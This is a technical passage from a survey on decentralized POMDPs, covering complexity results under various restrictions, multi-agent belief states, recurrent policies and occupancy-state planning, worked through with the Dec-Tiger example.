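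An infinite horizon lets a single agent ignore the time step if it sees the state and discounts later rewards, because it always has the same future ahead of it. But Madani and colleagues proved in 1999 that infinite-horizon POMDPs are undecidable under several definitions of the best policy. Bernstein and colleagues pointed out that this result carries over to Dec-POMDPs, which include POMDPs as a special case. It also carries over to two-agent Dec-MDPs, because adding an idle agent that sees the state turns a POMDP into one.

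With discounting, a planner can still approximate the best value by planning for only a finite number of steps. In Dec-Tiger, no reward exceeds 101 in absolute value. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted rewards after the first 66 steps total less than 1 in absolute value, so a planner that ignored them would lose less than 2. But the calculation is impractical, because each agent's policy for 66 steps needs $2^{66} - 1$ entries, about $7 \times 10^{19}$.

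### Agents that move and observe independently

Goldman and Zilberstein's main example has two robots trying to meet on a grid. Each robot knows its own position but can't see its partner, and a robot that tries to move sometimes stays where it is. The state has two parts, $s = (s_1, s_2)$, one for each robot's position. Transitions are independent if each part changes according to its own agent's actions alone:

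$$\Pr(s' \mid s, a) = P_1(s'_1 \mid s_1, a_1)\,P_2(s'_2 \mid s_2, a_2).$$

Observations are independent if what each agent sees depends only on its own part of the state and its own action. Transitions would no longer be independent if the robots could push the same obstacle, nor would observations if one robot could shine a torch on the area its partner was looking at. The reward can still depend on both agents, as it must if the robots are to meet.

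In a Dec-MDP with independent observations, each agent always knows its local state, meaning its own part of the state. *Agent Interactions in Decentralized Environments* (Allen, 2009) proves this by contradiction. If agent 1 could receive the same observation in two different local states, then that observation, paired with any observation of agent 2's, would occur in two different states of the whole system. This contradicts the definition of a Dec-MDP, in which each pair of observations determines a single state.

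Goldman and Zilberstein showed that an agent can also forget how it reached its local state. To see why, fix agent 2's policy and let $\mu^2_t(s_2, a_2)$ be the probability that agent 2 is in local state $s_2$ and takes action $a_2$ at step $t$. Nothing that agent 1 does or sees changes this probability. If agent 1 takes action $a_1$ in local state $s_1$ at step $t$, the team's expected reward for that step is therefore

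$$r_t(s_1, a_1) = \sum_{s_2, a_2} \mu^2_t(s_2, a_2)\,R\big((s_1, s_2), (a_1, a_2)\big).$$

Whatever policy agent 2 follows, agent 1 faces an ordinary MDP whose rewards change over time in a known way, so it can choose the best action from its current local state and the time step. We can therefore take any optimal joint policy and replace each agent's policy in turn with one that depends only on that agent's current local state and the time step, without losing any value.

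This saves a lot of memory. On a grid of 25 squares with ten steps, a robot's policy needs at most 250 entries. A table with an entry for every possible sequence of positions would need almost four trillion for the last step alone.

The policies are short and can be checked in polynomial time, so the problem is in NP. It is also NP-hard because it includes the one-step team problems that Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis studied. In the 3SAT version, for example, the environment can draw the variable and the clause independently, and the agents incur no penalty if the variable does not appear in the clause. Each agent's best response to the other's policy is easy to compute, but the planner may have to search exponentially many pairs of policies for the best one.

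Goldman and Zilberstein assume that the team starts in a known state. If the starting positions were random and correlated, a robot could infer something about its partner's starting position from its own, so it might need to remember where it started. It would not need to remember anything else, so its policy would still be short and the problem would still be in NP.

Goal states make the problem easier once the agents are independent. If there is only one goal and every action costs the same, each robot can take the quickest route to its own part of the goal, and the problem becomes P-complete. With several possible meeting places, the planner can work out the best pair of routes to each and choose the best pair overall. Goldman and Zilberstein proved that this method is optimal if a robot never has a reason to switch to another meeting place. Without that condition, a robot that drifts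 towards a different meeting place may do better to change its target, even though it cannot tell its partner.

### Independent agents with imperfect sensors

Goldman and Zilberstein left open whether independence still lowers the complexity when the agents' observations together do not determine the state, as would happen if the robots had unreliable position sensors. They conjectured that an optimal policy then depends on an agent's entire sequence of observations. *Complexity of Decentralized Control* (Allen and Zilberstein, 2009) did not settle the question, because its new hardness results all concern agents that can affect one another in some way besides the shared reward.

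A short argument, which appears in neither paper, shows that independence does help. The problem is PSPACE-complete when the horizon is shorter than the number of states. Since the agents do not influence each other, the expected reward at step $t$ is

$$\sum_{s_1, a_1, s_2, a_2} \mu^1_t(s_1, a_1)\,\mu^2_t(s_2, a_2)\,R\big((s_1, s_2), (a_1, a_2)\big).$$

An agent's policy may have exponentially many entries, but it affects the team's value only through the probabilities $\mu^i_t(s_i, a_i)$. Each agent has only $|S_i| \times |A_i| \times h$ of these.

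A nondeterministic machine can compute each agent's totals without storing the whole policy. It goes through agent 1's histories one branch at a time, guesses an action for each history, and adds the resulting probabilities to running totals. It can discard a guessed action once it has explored everything that can follow that history. It then does the same for agent 2 and computes the value from both sets of totals, using polynomial memory throughout. Walter Savitch proved in 1970 that any problem a nondeterministic machine can solve in polynomial memory is in PSPACE, so this problem is too. It is also PSPACE-hard, because it includes ordinary POMDPs as the case where the second agent has nothing to do.

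With its partner's policy fixed, an agent faces a POMDP of its own, so it needs only the time step and its belief about its local state, not its entire sequence of observations. But different histories can lead to exponentially many different beliefs.

The argument fails in a general Dec-POMDP because the agents' histories are correlated. The joint probability of their local states and actions is no longer the product of each agent's individual probabilities, and the consequences of an agent's choice after a given history can depend on its partner's history.

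### Small departures from independence

If the rewards are independent as well, for example because the team's reward is the sum of one reward for each agent, a Dec-MDP splits into separate MDPs and is easy to solve. Independent rewards alone leave the problem NEXP-complete, as Allen and Zilberstein showed by modifying the tiling reduction so that each agent had its own reward.

The same complexity holds in two models that researchers designed to keep interactions simple. In both, each agent knows its own local state and has its own reward.

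In the first model, the effects of an agent's actions can depend on whether its partner has already caused some event. For example, one agent may be unable to finish a task until the other has completed an earlier part. The problem is NEXP-complete if the number of such dependencies can grow in proportion to the number of states, but it is in NP if that number grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. Allen and Zilberstein's argument relies on an existing algorithm whose running time is exponential in the number of dependencies, so a logarithmic number adds only a polynomial factor.

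In the second model, agents can affect each other only by changing which actions are available. Allen and Zilberstein describe two people who ignore each other but share a rowboat for crossing a stream. If one takes it across, the other can't use it. Earlier work had shown only that these problems were NP-hard, but they are NEXP-complete. The hardness proof records each agent's actions in the other's local state and uses the available actions to enforce the tiling rules. Allen and Zilberstein add that specialised methods have solved many interesting problems in both models, so the worst case may not be typical.

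Restrictions on rewards can still save the planner memory. *Structural Results for Cooperative Decentralized Control Models* (Dibangoye, Buffet and Simonin, 2015) considers rewards that depend on the state but not on the actions. In general, an exact planner describes the value of a future plan with one number for every combination of state and joint history. By the sixth step of a problem the size of Dec-Tiger, that is 2,048 numbers. If rewards depend only on the state, two numbers are enough. The worst case does not improve, because a modeller can put any problem into this form by recording the latest joint action in the state. The agents' policies are also no shorter.

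If the team faces a competing team, the problem's complexity can rise to NEXP with an NP oracle, the class of problems that a NEXP machine can solve if it can also get the answer to any NP problem in one step.

### Free and costly communication

A team that shares every observation instantly and without penalty acts as a single agent, which removes the difficulty caused by decentralisation but not the difficulty caused by poor sensors. A Dec-MDP becomes an MDP, which is P-complete, while any other Dec-POMDP becomes a POMDP, which is still PSPACE-hard.

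If sending messages carries a penalty, the problem can be as hard as it is without communication. Goldman and Zilberstein extended the Dec-POMDP with a set of messages, a penalty for sending them, and a chance to send one after each observation. If the penalty is too high for messages to be worth sending, the agents face the original problem, so the extended problem is at least as hard. Adding messages doesn't move the problem into a harder class, because a modeller can represent a message as an action that the partner observes, with one extra bit in the state to show whether the agents are currently moving or communicating. The general problem remains NEXP-complete, and Dec-MDPs with independent transitions and observations remain NP-complete.

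It can be easy to decide what agents should communicate even when the timing is hard to decide. If all messages in a Dec-MDP carry the same penalty and the agents exchange them simultaneously, they need only send their latest observations, which together reveal the state. If the penalties differ, a robot may do better to send a message with a lower penalty, such as one coordinate or its distance from a landmark.

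*A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray, 2026) studies problems in which communication is unreliable, such as evacuating patients by aircraft and boat. In its semi-decentralised model, the time until an agent can next share information is random and can depend on the state and on what the agents do. An agent may therefore choose an action partly because it makes later communication more likely. The model includes the case where agents can always communicate and the case where they never can. The latter is an ordinary Dec-POMDP, so finite-horizon planning in this model is NEXP-hard. Al-Husseini and colleagues developed an exact algorithm and tested it on the evacuation problem and on versions of four standard benchmarks.

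### Sharing information in one direction

Under hierarchical information sharing, each agent sees everything the agent below it sees and does. Peralez and colleagues give the example of a line of self-driving vehicles in which each vehicle passes its information to the one behind. With two agents, this is one-sided sharing, where one agent knows everything the other knows but not the reverse.

Three-step Dec-Tiger shows how this helps. If agent 2 hears both its own sounds and agent 1's, then by the last step agent 1 has one of four possible histories and agent 2 has one of sixteen. With three actions each, they have $3^4 \times 3^{16}$ possible joint rules for that step, or about 3.5 billion.

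The planner can avoid comparing them all by taking each of agent 1's four histories separately and trying the three actions. For each action, it finds agent 2's best action for each of the four sequences that agent 2 may itself have heard. This takes $4 \times 3 \times 4 \times 3 = 144$ evaluations. It works because agent 2 knows agent 1's history and can adapt to it, so the planner's choice after one of agent 1's histories does not constrain its choice after another.

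Peralez and colleagues proved that the same approach works at every stage of planning and for any number of agents in a hierarchy, and that it exponentially reduces the computation needed at each stage. But the number of histories still grows exponentially with the horizon, and the problem remains at least PSPACE-hard because it includes POMDPs.

### Knowing why a partner acted

Control theorists call the pattern of who knows what, and when, an information structure. It is quasi-classical if, whenever one agent's action can affect another's information, the second agent also knows what the first knew when it acted. Witsenhausen's example is not quasi-classical because the second controller does not know the original number, so the first can gain by signalling through its shift.

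*Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (Liu, You and Zhang, 2026) studies teams that learn what to share as well as how to act. The agents already share some information under a fixed rule and can share more at a penalty. The paper shows that the problem is intractable in general if the information structure is not quasi-classical before the additional sharing. Starting with a quasi-classical structure is not enough, because the additional sharing can make it no longer quasi-classical. The paper gives conditions that prevent this and shows that the problem can be intractable when they do not hold.

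For several kinds of problem that meet the conditions, the algorithms run in quasi-polynomial time, such as $N^{\log N}$, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. If the agents have to learn how their environment works, the amount of experience they need is also quasi-polynomial.

### Interchangeable agents

The number of joint policies usually grows exponentially with the number of agents. It grows more slowly if agents are interchangeable, so that only the number of agents taking each action matters. For example, there are 495 ways for eight of twelve agents to take action $a$ and the other four to take action $b$. With interchangeable agents, all 495 have the same effect, so the model needs only one entry for them.

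In 2022, Braun and colleagues used this idea to reduce the size of the model and the computation needed to evaluate a joint policy from exponential to polynomial in the number of agents. But they also defined policies by how many agents made each observation, which left the number of possible policies exponential. Karabulut and Braun (2026), in *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs*, solved this problem by giving each agent an ordinary policy based on its own observations and counting how many agents follow each policy.

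With two actions, two observations and two steps, each agent has eight possible policies. Twelve agents therefore have $8^{12}$ joint policies, or about 69 billion. If we only count how many agents follow each policy, there are 50,388 possibilities. In general, $N$ agents with $J$ possible policies each have

$$\binom{N + J - 1}{J - 1}$$

possibilities. For a fixed $J$, this is a polynomial in $N$.

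$J$ still grows doubly exponentially with the horizon. Adding a third step to the example raises $J$ from 8 to 128, and the number of possibilities for twelve agents rises to about $7 \times 10^{16}$. Karabulut and Braun's polynomial bound therefore assumes that the horizon and the numbers of actions, observations and groups of interchangeable agents are fixed. They also note that counting is worthwhile only for large teams. In two-step Dec-Tiger, for example, it only reduces 729 joint policies to 378.

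### The restrictions compared

All rows except the one for infinite horizons assume a finite horizon shorter than the number of states.

| Restriction | Worst-case complexity | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| None | NEXP-complete | Policies can be exponentially long, and the agents' choices are linked |
| Approximate solution | Still NEXP-hard | Even a rough estimate of the best value can settle a NEXP problem |
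| Goal states only | NEXP-complete | Agents still have to remember their observations |
| Infinite horizon | Undecidable | Includes infinite-horizon POMDPs |
| Dec-MDP with independent transitions and observations | NP-complete | The local state and time step are enough to act on |
| The same, with one goal and equal action costs | P-complete | Each agent takes its own quickest route |
| Dec-POMDP with independent transitions and observations | PSPACE-complete | A short list of probabilities determines each policy's effect on the team |
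| Dec-MDP with independent transitions, observations and rewards | P-complete | Splits into separate MDPs |
| Independent rewards only | NEXP-complete | Agents still affect one another's states and observations |
| Free sharing, state revealed | P-complete | The team acts as one MDP agent |
| Free sharing, state still hidden | PSPACE-complete | The team acts as one POMDP agent |
| Costly messages | NEXP-complete | Silence may be the best choice |
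| Communication that comes and goes | NEXP-hard | Agents may never be able to communicate |
| Hierarchical sharing | At least PSPACE-hard | Includes POMDPs, though each planning stage is exponentially cheaper |
| Quasi-classical structure with further conditions | Quasi-polynomial time in several cases | Agents know what lay behind the actions that affect their information |
| Interchangeable agents | Polynomial in the number of agents if all else is fixed | Only the number following each policy matters |

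## What an agent must remember for its situation to be Markov

In a Dec-MDP with independent transitions and observations, an agent can act optimally on its current local state and the time step. Most agents need to remember more, but a full local history grows at every step. A good summary would keep everything useful from the history and discard the rest. For a single agent, a belief about the state does this. In a team, the summary must also cover what the partners may have seen.

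### One agent's belief

Suppose a lone agent has history $h$ and belief $b(s) = \Pr(s \mid h)$. It takes action $a$ and observes $o$. Its new belief in state $s'$ is the probability of reaching $s'$ and observing $o$, divided by the probability of observing $o$ at all. The agent was in state $s$ with probability $b(s)$, moved from there to $s'$ with probability $\Pr(s' \mid s, a)$, and then observed $o$ with probability $\Pr(o \mid a, s')$. The history does not appear in the last two probabilities because the state is Markov. Adding up over the states it may have started from gives

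$$b'(s') = \frac{\Pr(o \mid a, s') \sum_s \Pr(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid b, a)}.$$

The denominator is the numerator summed over all $s'$, so the new probabilities add up to 1.

The agent can now forget its history because the same action is best after any two histories of the same length that lead to the same belief. At the last step, the expected reward for action $a$ is $\sum_s b(s) R(s, a)$, which depends only on the belief, so the same action is best after both. One step earlier, the two histories also give the same probability for each next observation and the same new belief after it, so the same action is best again. The argument continues back to the first step. In their work on policy iteration, Bernstein and colleagues credit this result to Karl Åström (1965). The belief is what statisticians call a sufficient statistic, a summary that loses nothing relevant.

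The saving can be large. If a lone agent listens for the tiger and each sound is correct with probability 0.85, every "left" multiplies the odds that the tiger is on the left by 17/3, and every "right" divides them by the same amount. The agent's belief therefore depends only on the number of "left" sounds minus the number of "right" sounds. Ten sounds can form 1,024 sequences, but they lead to only eleven different beliefs.

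### Partners as part of the hidden state

Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis point out in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* that no agent in a team can keep a single belief of this kind while acting, because it does not know its partners' actions and observations. Even if an agent knew the right probability for each state, it would still have to predict its partners' next actions, which depend on what they have seen.

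In a Dec-POMDP, the planner fixes the policies in advance and every agent knows them. The partner's action is therefore a known function of the partner's history, so a probability for each possible history is enough. The agent doesn't need a belief about its partner's belief, which would include a belief about its own belief, and so on. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) develops a model in which agents do reason about one another in this way.

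Nair and colleagues used this fact to turn one agent's problem into an ordinary POMDP. Suppose there are two agents and agent 2 has a fixed policy, where $\pi_2(a_2 \mid h_2)$ is the probability that it takes action $a_2$ after history $h_2$. From agent 1's point of view, the hidden state is the pair $(s, h_2)$. This pair is Markov because agent 2's history determines the probabilities of its next action, the state and the joint action determine how the surroundings change, and agent 2's new history is its old one with the latest action and observation added.

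Agent 1's multi-agent belief is its probability distribution $B(s, h_2)$ over these pairs. After agent 1 takes action $a_1$ and observes $o_1$, Bayes' rule gives

$$B'\big(s', (h_2, a_2, o_2)\big) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_2(a_2 \mid h_2)\, \sum_s B(s, h_2)\, \Pr(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2)\, \Pr(o_1, o_2 \mid a_1, a_2, s'),$$

where $Z$ is the probability of observing $o_1$ given the old belief and $a_1$. The formula has the same form as before, with an extra factor for the partner's choice of action. It adds up over old states but not over old partner histories, because each new history contains the old one.

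The argument for a single agent now applies unchanged. Agent 1 needs only the multi-agent belief and the time step to play a best response, which is the policy that is best for it while its partner's policy stays fixed. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling, 2019) gives the general construction, which works for any number of partners and for agents with different reward functions. Methods that plan during play need the same kind of belief. In *Learned Belief Search* (2021), for example, agents start from a policy that they all know and try to improve it during play, so their beliefs have to cover their partners' histories as well as the state.

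### Dec-Tiger after two sounds

Suppose both agents in Dec-Tiger listen at the first step and agent 1 hears "left". Before normalising, the entry for "tiger left, partner heard left" is $0.5 \times 0.85 \times 0.85 = 0.36125$. Dividing by 0.5, the probability that agent 1 hears "left", gives 0.7225. The other three entries are 0.1275 for "tiger left, partner heard right", 0.0225 for "tiger right, partner heard left" and 0.1275 for "tiger right, partner heard right".

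If both agents listen again and agent 1 hears "left" a second time, another update gives the following belief. The middle row combines the partner's two mixed histories.

| Partner's two sounds | Tiger left | Tiger right | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Left both times | 70.07% | 0.07% | 70.14% |
| One of each | 24.73% | 0.77% | 25.50% |
| Right both times | 2.18% | 2.18% | 4.36% |
| Total | 96.98% | 3.02% | 100% |

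Agent 1 is 97% sure that the tiger is on the left, but gives only a 70% chance that its partner heard the same two sounds. Whether it should act on that belief about the tiger depends on what its partner does in the other 30% of cases.

Suppose the third step is the last and a cautious partner follows the optimal policy, opening a door only if it heard the tiger on the same side twice. If agent 1 opens the right door, it gains 20 in most cases where the partner heard "left" twice, usually gains 9 when the partner listens, and loses 100 in the 4.36% of cases where the partner opens the left door. Its average reward is 11.06.

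A hasty partner chooses a door using only the last sound it heard. That sound is "right" in 17% of cases, and the agents then open different doors. With this partner, opening the right door has an average reward of −0.85. The table also includes a stubborn partner that always opens the left door at the third step.

| Agent 1's action | Cautious partner | Hasty partner | Stubborn partner |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
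| Opens right | 11.06 | −0.85 | −100.00 |
| Listens | 3.72 | −7.50 | −97.68 |
| Opens left | −95.70 | −89.65 | −47.89 |

Agent 1 has the same evidence about the tiger in all three columns. But with the stubborn partner, its best choice is to open the door that almost certainly hides the tiger, because the penalty is smaller when both agents open that door than when they open different doors.

Once agent 1 knows which partner it has, the time step and its probability for the tiger's position are enough for it to remember in the first three steps. While both agents are listening, the sounds they hear are independent given the tiger's position, so agent 1's probability for that position determines the probability of each partner history.

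This stops being true once someone opens a door. Suppose the game has a fourth step, and the partner is cautious at the third step and repeats the same action at the fourth. If agent 1 opened a door at the third step, the tiger's position has been reset and is 50–50 again, whatever agent 1 heard earlier. But if agent 1 heard "left" twice, its partner probably opened the right door and will do so again. Agent 1 then loses 26.6 on average by opening the right door, 34.8 by listening and 82.5 by opening the left door. If it heard "right" twice, the figures for the two doors are swapped. The time step and agent 1's belief about the tiger are the same in both cases, but the best action differs. The partner's policy here is poor, but a best response has to allow for whatever policy the partner has.

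### How the belief grows

A lone agent's belief always has one entry for each state. A multi-agent belief has one for each combination of a state and the partners' histories. With one partner that follows a deterministic policy, the number of entries after $t$ observations is

$$|S| \times |O_2|^t.$$

In Dec-Tiger, the belief has 8 entries after two sounds and 2,048 after ten. With four partners instead of one, it would have about 2.2 trillion after ten. If a single partner chooses its actions randomly, they can't be worked out from its observations, so the belief must also cover its possible actions and has about 121 million entries after ten steps.

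For short horizons the calculation is still practical. Nair and colleagues' planning method, Joint Equilibrium-based Search for Policies (JESP), computes a best response for one agent at a time until no agent can improve. For three-step Dec-Tiger, a version that tried every policy of the agent it was improving took more than five minutes. A version that worked backwards through the reachable multi-agent beliefs took almost no time, and it planned seven steps in about 30 seconds on a 2003 desktop computer.

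Even when each agent's policy is an exact best response to the other's, the joint policy may not be the best one. Nair and colleagues also tried a reward table in which the agents lose nothing if they open the right-hand door together and find the tiger. With two steps, opening that door together both times earns 20 on average. But if both agents plan to listen twice, for a total of −4, neither can gain by changing its policy alone. JESP sometimes stopped at a worse joint policy, although restarting it from random policies could find the best one.

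The belief stops growing if the partner has limited memory. A finite-state controller is a policy with a fixed set of internal nodes. Each node specifies an action, and the next observation determines which node comes next. *Solving infinite-horizon Dec-POMDPs using Finite State Controllers within JESP* (2021) replaces the partner's history in the hidden state with its current node. Dec-Tiger has two states, so if the partner has four nodes, there are eight combinations of state and node, however long the game lasts. The method also puts the agent's own latest observation into the hidden state, because the two agents' observations may be correlated and the partner's node does not record exactly what the partner saw.

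Occasional communication helps in a similar way. *Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs* (2025) separates the history two agents share from the data each has not yet shared. An agent then needs to consider only what its partner's unshared data might be. If two agents in Dec-Tiger pooled everything they had heard and then each heard three more sounds, each would have eight partner histories to consider, even if the game had already lasted a hundred steps. To coordinate their actions, each agent would also have to consider what the other might think the first had heard.

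Much of a partner's history is often irrelevant to the agent's own task. Oliehoek and colleagues give the example of a waiter who needs to know how long a dish will take but not how the cook prepares it. In another example, two robots search a house for a lost object, and both learn immediately when either finds it. In the version they analyse first, a robot can leave its partner's position out of its model. It needs only the probability that its partner will find the object next, given what has happened so far in its own part of the problem. They proved that an agent can compute an exact best response from a smaller model of this kind, though working out the right probabilities can be difficult.

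### Three uses of history

An agent may use its history to infer the state. Of the three uses, only this one concerns the environment alone, and a single agent with imperfect sensors needs it just as much. In Dec-Tiger, hearing the tiger on the left a second time raises the probability that it is there from 85% to 97%.

An agent may use its history to predict its partners as well as to infer the hidden state. Usually the same observations serve both purposes, since those that reveal the tiger's position also suggest what the partner heard. In the four-step example, the first two sounds contain no information about the tiger's position after it moves, but they still help agent 1 predict which door its partner will open.

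Finally, an agent may need to keep track of its own part in a plan. Suppose two agents in Dec-Tiger agree to listen twice, choose a door and start again. An agent that hears "left" must know whether this is the first or second sound of the round, and a clock is enough for this. If the plan is partly random, the agent must also remember what it chose. An agent that tossed a coin to decide whether to open a door, and then forgot the result, would not know whether the next sound carried any information about the tiger.

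Keeping track of a plan can make the other two uses unnecessary. If everything follows a fixed timetable, the time step determines both the state and the partners' next actions. A multi-agent belief would then put all its probability on a single possibility, and an agent that only counted steps would act just as well as one that computed the belief. So if an agent performs worse without its memory, that alone doesn't show that it was reasoning about its partners, because it may only have lost track of where it was in the plan.

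### Partners that are still learning

The multi-agent belief update contains the partner's policy, $\pi_2$. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, agents usually learn at the same time, so this policy changes during training. Suppose agent 1 has heard "left" twice and opens the right door. Early in training its partner may be hasty, which makes the average reward −0.85. If the partner later becomes cautious, the average rises to 11.06. Agent 1's history within the game is the same in both cases. If the agent averages equal amounts of experience from the two periods, it will estimate the value at 5.10, which is wrong for both of the partner's policies.

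*The world of Independent learners is not Markovian* (Laurent, Matignon and Le Fort-Piat, 2011) gives formal conditions under which an agent's situation is not Markov when agents learn separately and do not communicate. The conditions depend on whether different experiences lead a partner to learn different behaviour, which the paper calls divergent learning paths, and on whether an agent can observe the effects of its partners' actions. When these conditions hold, a partner's past experience affects what the agent will see next, even though the agent's description of its present situation does not include that experience.

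A partner whose policy is fixed but unknown is easier to deal with. If agent 1 knows that its partner is either cautious or hasty, it can add the partner's type to the hidden state and keep a probability for each type. It may then learn the type from its history, although in Dec-Tiger it learns nothing about the type as long as both types would listen.

In principle, the same approach also works when the partner is learning. Oliehoek and colleagues allow a partner's policy to be any rule that maps its history to action probabilities, which they point out includes learning algorithms such as Q-learning. If agent 1 knew the algorithm and its starting point, it could treat a learning partner as one with a fixed but very complicated policy. The relevant history would then have to cover all of training, including any rewards the partner had learned from. After 1,000 games with three sounds each,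 a partner in Dec-Tiger could have heard $2^{3000}$ different sequences. An agent that clears its memory at the start of each game cannot track this history.

The difficulty disappears when training ends and the policies stop changing. Each agent then faces an ordinary POMDP again, though it learned while its partners were behaving differently. A later survey by Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, lists five reasons why independent learners fail to coordinate. One is non-stationarity, the problem of changing partners. Another is that a partner's exploratory actions can disrupt an agent's learning.

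### The argument that recurrent policies recover a Markov signal

Recurrent policies are a natural choice for Dec-POMDPs, because a network with a hidden state can in principle remember whatever its agent needs from the past. In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) say it is tempting to conclude from the success of these networks that they must be recovering a Markov signal by reasoning about their surroundings and partners. This argument depends on premises of quite different kinds.

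| Premise | Status |
|---|---|
| 1. An agent's latest observation is not Markov in general. | Theorem; one counterexample, such as Dec-Tiger, proves it |
| 2. If the partners' policies are fixed, the multi-agent belief and the time step are enough for a best response. | Theorem |
| 3. An agent's history determines its multi-agent belief, given the model and the partners' policies. | Theorem; it follows from Bayes' rule |
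| 4. A recurrent network can carry the information in that belief. | Theorem for a large enough network and a finite horizon; empirical for a network of a particular size |
| 5. The partners' policies are fixed. | Usually false during training, true once it ends |
| 6. Training produces a network that carries this information. | Empirical |
| 7. Teams with recurrent policies perform well. | Empirical, and different for each task |
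| 8. A team could not perform well on these tasks without this information. | Depends on the task |

With a finite horizon, a large enough network can satisfy the fourth premise, because there are finitely many histories and each could have its own hidden state. But a full history is always enough to act on, so storing it would not show that the network had inferred anything from it. The more interesting claim is that training makes a network of practical size summarise its history much as a belief would, but no theorem guarantees this. The network isn't given the model or its partners' policies, so it has to learn their effects from experience, and ordinary reinforcement learning rewards good actions, not accurate beliefs.

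Because of the eighth premise, performance alone can't show whether an agent represents a multi-agent belief. The theorems show that such a belief is sufficient for a best response, but not that it is necessary. In three-step Dec-Tiger, an agent can follow the optimal policy by remembering the time step and its first sound, then checking whether the second sound matches. It doesn't need to represent the 97% or the 70%, although the planner needed such probabilities to find the policy.

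Some tasks require neither memory nor observations. If two agents earn a reward whenever they choose the same action, they can learn to always choose the first one, and each will then predict the other perfectly. Tessera and colleagues argue that a team's success doesn't show that its agents have recovered a Markov signal. They cite trained teams that did well while making little use of observations or memory.

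A better test would therefore check whether the network distinguishes between histories after which the best actions differ. For example, the four-step version of Dec-Tiger has two histories with the same belief about the tiger but different predictions about the partner. A network that played well after both would have to keep some information about the partner, or at least remember which door it had opened. But its success would not show that it had computed a probability for each of the partner's histories.

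### What the complexity theorem is about

Tessera and colleagues explain the use of recurrent networks partly by stating that computing an exact multi-agent belief is NEXP-complete, and cite Bernstein and colleagues for this. But Bernstein and colleagues proved that a different problem is NEXP-complete, namely deciding whether any joint policy reaches a given value within a finite horizon. No policies are given in that problem, whereas an agent must know its partners' policies before it can compute a multi-agent belief.

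Once those policies are fixed, the agent can compute the belief without guessing, by applying Bayes' rule to each entry. The belief may have exponentially many entries, which can make it impractical to store in full, but a long answer does not make a problem NEXP-complete. If the partner's policy is a table with an entry for every history, the belief at any step is at most $|S|$ times as long as that table, and updating it takes time polynomial in the combined size of the model and that table.

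The partner's policy might instead be a short program that needs little memory. Over a short horizon, an agent could still find the probability of any partner action using polynomial memory, by going through the partner's possible histories one at a time and keeping running totals. If the task were NEXP-complete, every problem in NEXP would be solvable in polynomial memory, so PSPACE, EXP and NEXP would be the same class, which most theorists doubt.

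*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an explanation closer to the theorem. It attributes the jump in complexity, from PSPACE for POMDPs to NEXP for Dec-POMDPs, to the lack of a common belief state. Agents with different histories have different multi-agent beliefs, so they have no single belief they could all use to choose their actions. This is an interpretation, since the hardness proof uses tilings and does not mention beliefs, but it fits the fact that the team's problem becomes a POMDP again if the agents share all their observations.

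Recurrent networks still have a practical use as approximations, because exact multi-agent beliefs can be exponentially long. But even if these beliefs could be computed quickly, the planner would still have the harder problem of choosing the policies they depend on. Changing agent 2's policy changes agent 1's beliefs and best response, which can in turn make a different policy best for agent 2. To find the best joint policy, the planner therefore has to choose all the policies together. For that it needs the occupancy state, a probability distribution over states and joint histories that summarises the whole team's situation.

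## Planning for the whole team at once

A planner that writes every agent's policy in advance knows less than any agent about how a particular run is going. But because it chooses all the policies, it can calculate the probability of everything that might happen to the team. Those probabilities let it treat planning as a Markov problem, which no agent can do from its own observations alone.

### The occupancy state

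The planner can build the policies one step at a time. For step $t$ it gives each agent a decision rule, which assigns an action to every local history that the agent might have by then. With two agents, let $d_t$ be the pair of rules $d^1_t$ and $d^2_t$. The occupancy state is the probability distribution

$$\xi_t(s, h_1, h_2) = \Pr(s, h_1, h_2 \mid b_0, d_0, \ldots, d_{t-1})$$

over the current state and both agents' histories, given the starting distribution and the rules chosen so far.

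In 2016, Dibangoye and colleagues used this distribution to turn a Dec-POMDP into an MDP for the planner. Peralez, Delage and colleagues (2024), in *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs*, set out the construction. For each pair of histories, the planner looks up the actions $a_1 = d^1_t(h_1)$ and $a_2 = d^2_t(h_2)$ and passes the probability on to whatever can happen next:

$$\xi_{t+1}\big(s', (h_1, a_1, o_1), (h_2, a_2, o_2)\big) = \sum_s \xi_t(s, h_1, h_2)\, \Pr(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2)\, \Pr(o_1, o_2 \mid a_1, a_2, s').$$

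Histories that contain any other action have probability zero. The formula resembles an agent's belief update, but it has no division by the probability of an observation, because the planner observes nothing. The current occupancy state and the chosen rules therefore determine the next one exactly. They also determine the expected reward for the step,

$$\rho(\xi_t, d_t) = \sum_{s, h_1, h_2} \xi_t(s, h_1, h_2)\, R\big(s, d^1_t(h_1), d^2_t(h_2)\big).$$

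The planner can forget how it arrived at $\xi_t$ and solve the problem backwards from the last step. If $T$ is the update above, the best value still obtainable is

$$V_t(\xi) = \max_{d_t} \big[\rho(\xi, d_t) + V_{t+1}(T(\xi, d_t))\big],$$

with a value of zero once the team has finished.

In Dec-Tiger, if both agents listen at the first step, the occupancy state becomes:

| Agent 1 heard, agent 2 heard | Tiger left | Tiger right |
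|---|---:|---:|
| Left, left | 36.125% | 1.125% |
| Left, right | 6.375% | 6.375% |
| Right, left | 6.375% | 6.375% |
| Right, right | 1.125% | 36.125% |

If only one step remains, the planner evaluates each pair of rules against this table. The best pair has both agents listen again regardless of what they heard, so the two-step game is worth −4.

### Why the agents cannot use it as their own state

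The planner's table covers every run. An agent that hears "left" can compute its multi-agent belief by discarding the bottom two rows and doubling the other entries. It still doesn't know which of the two remaining rows it is in, because it doesn't observe what its partner heard.

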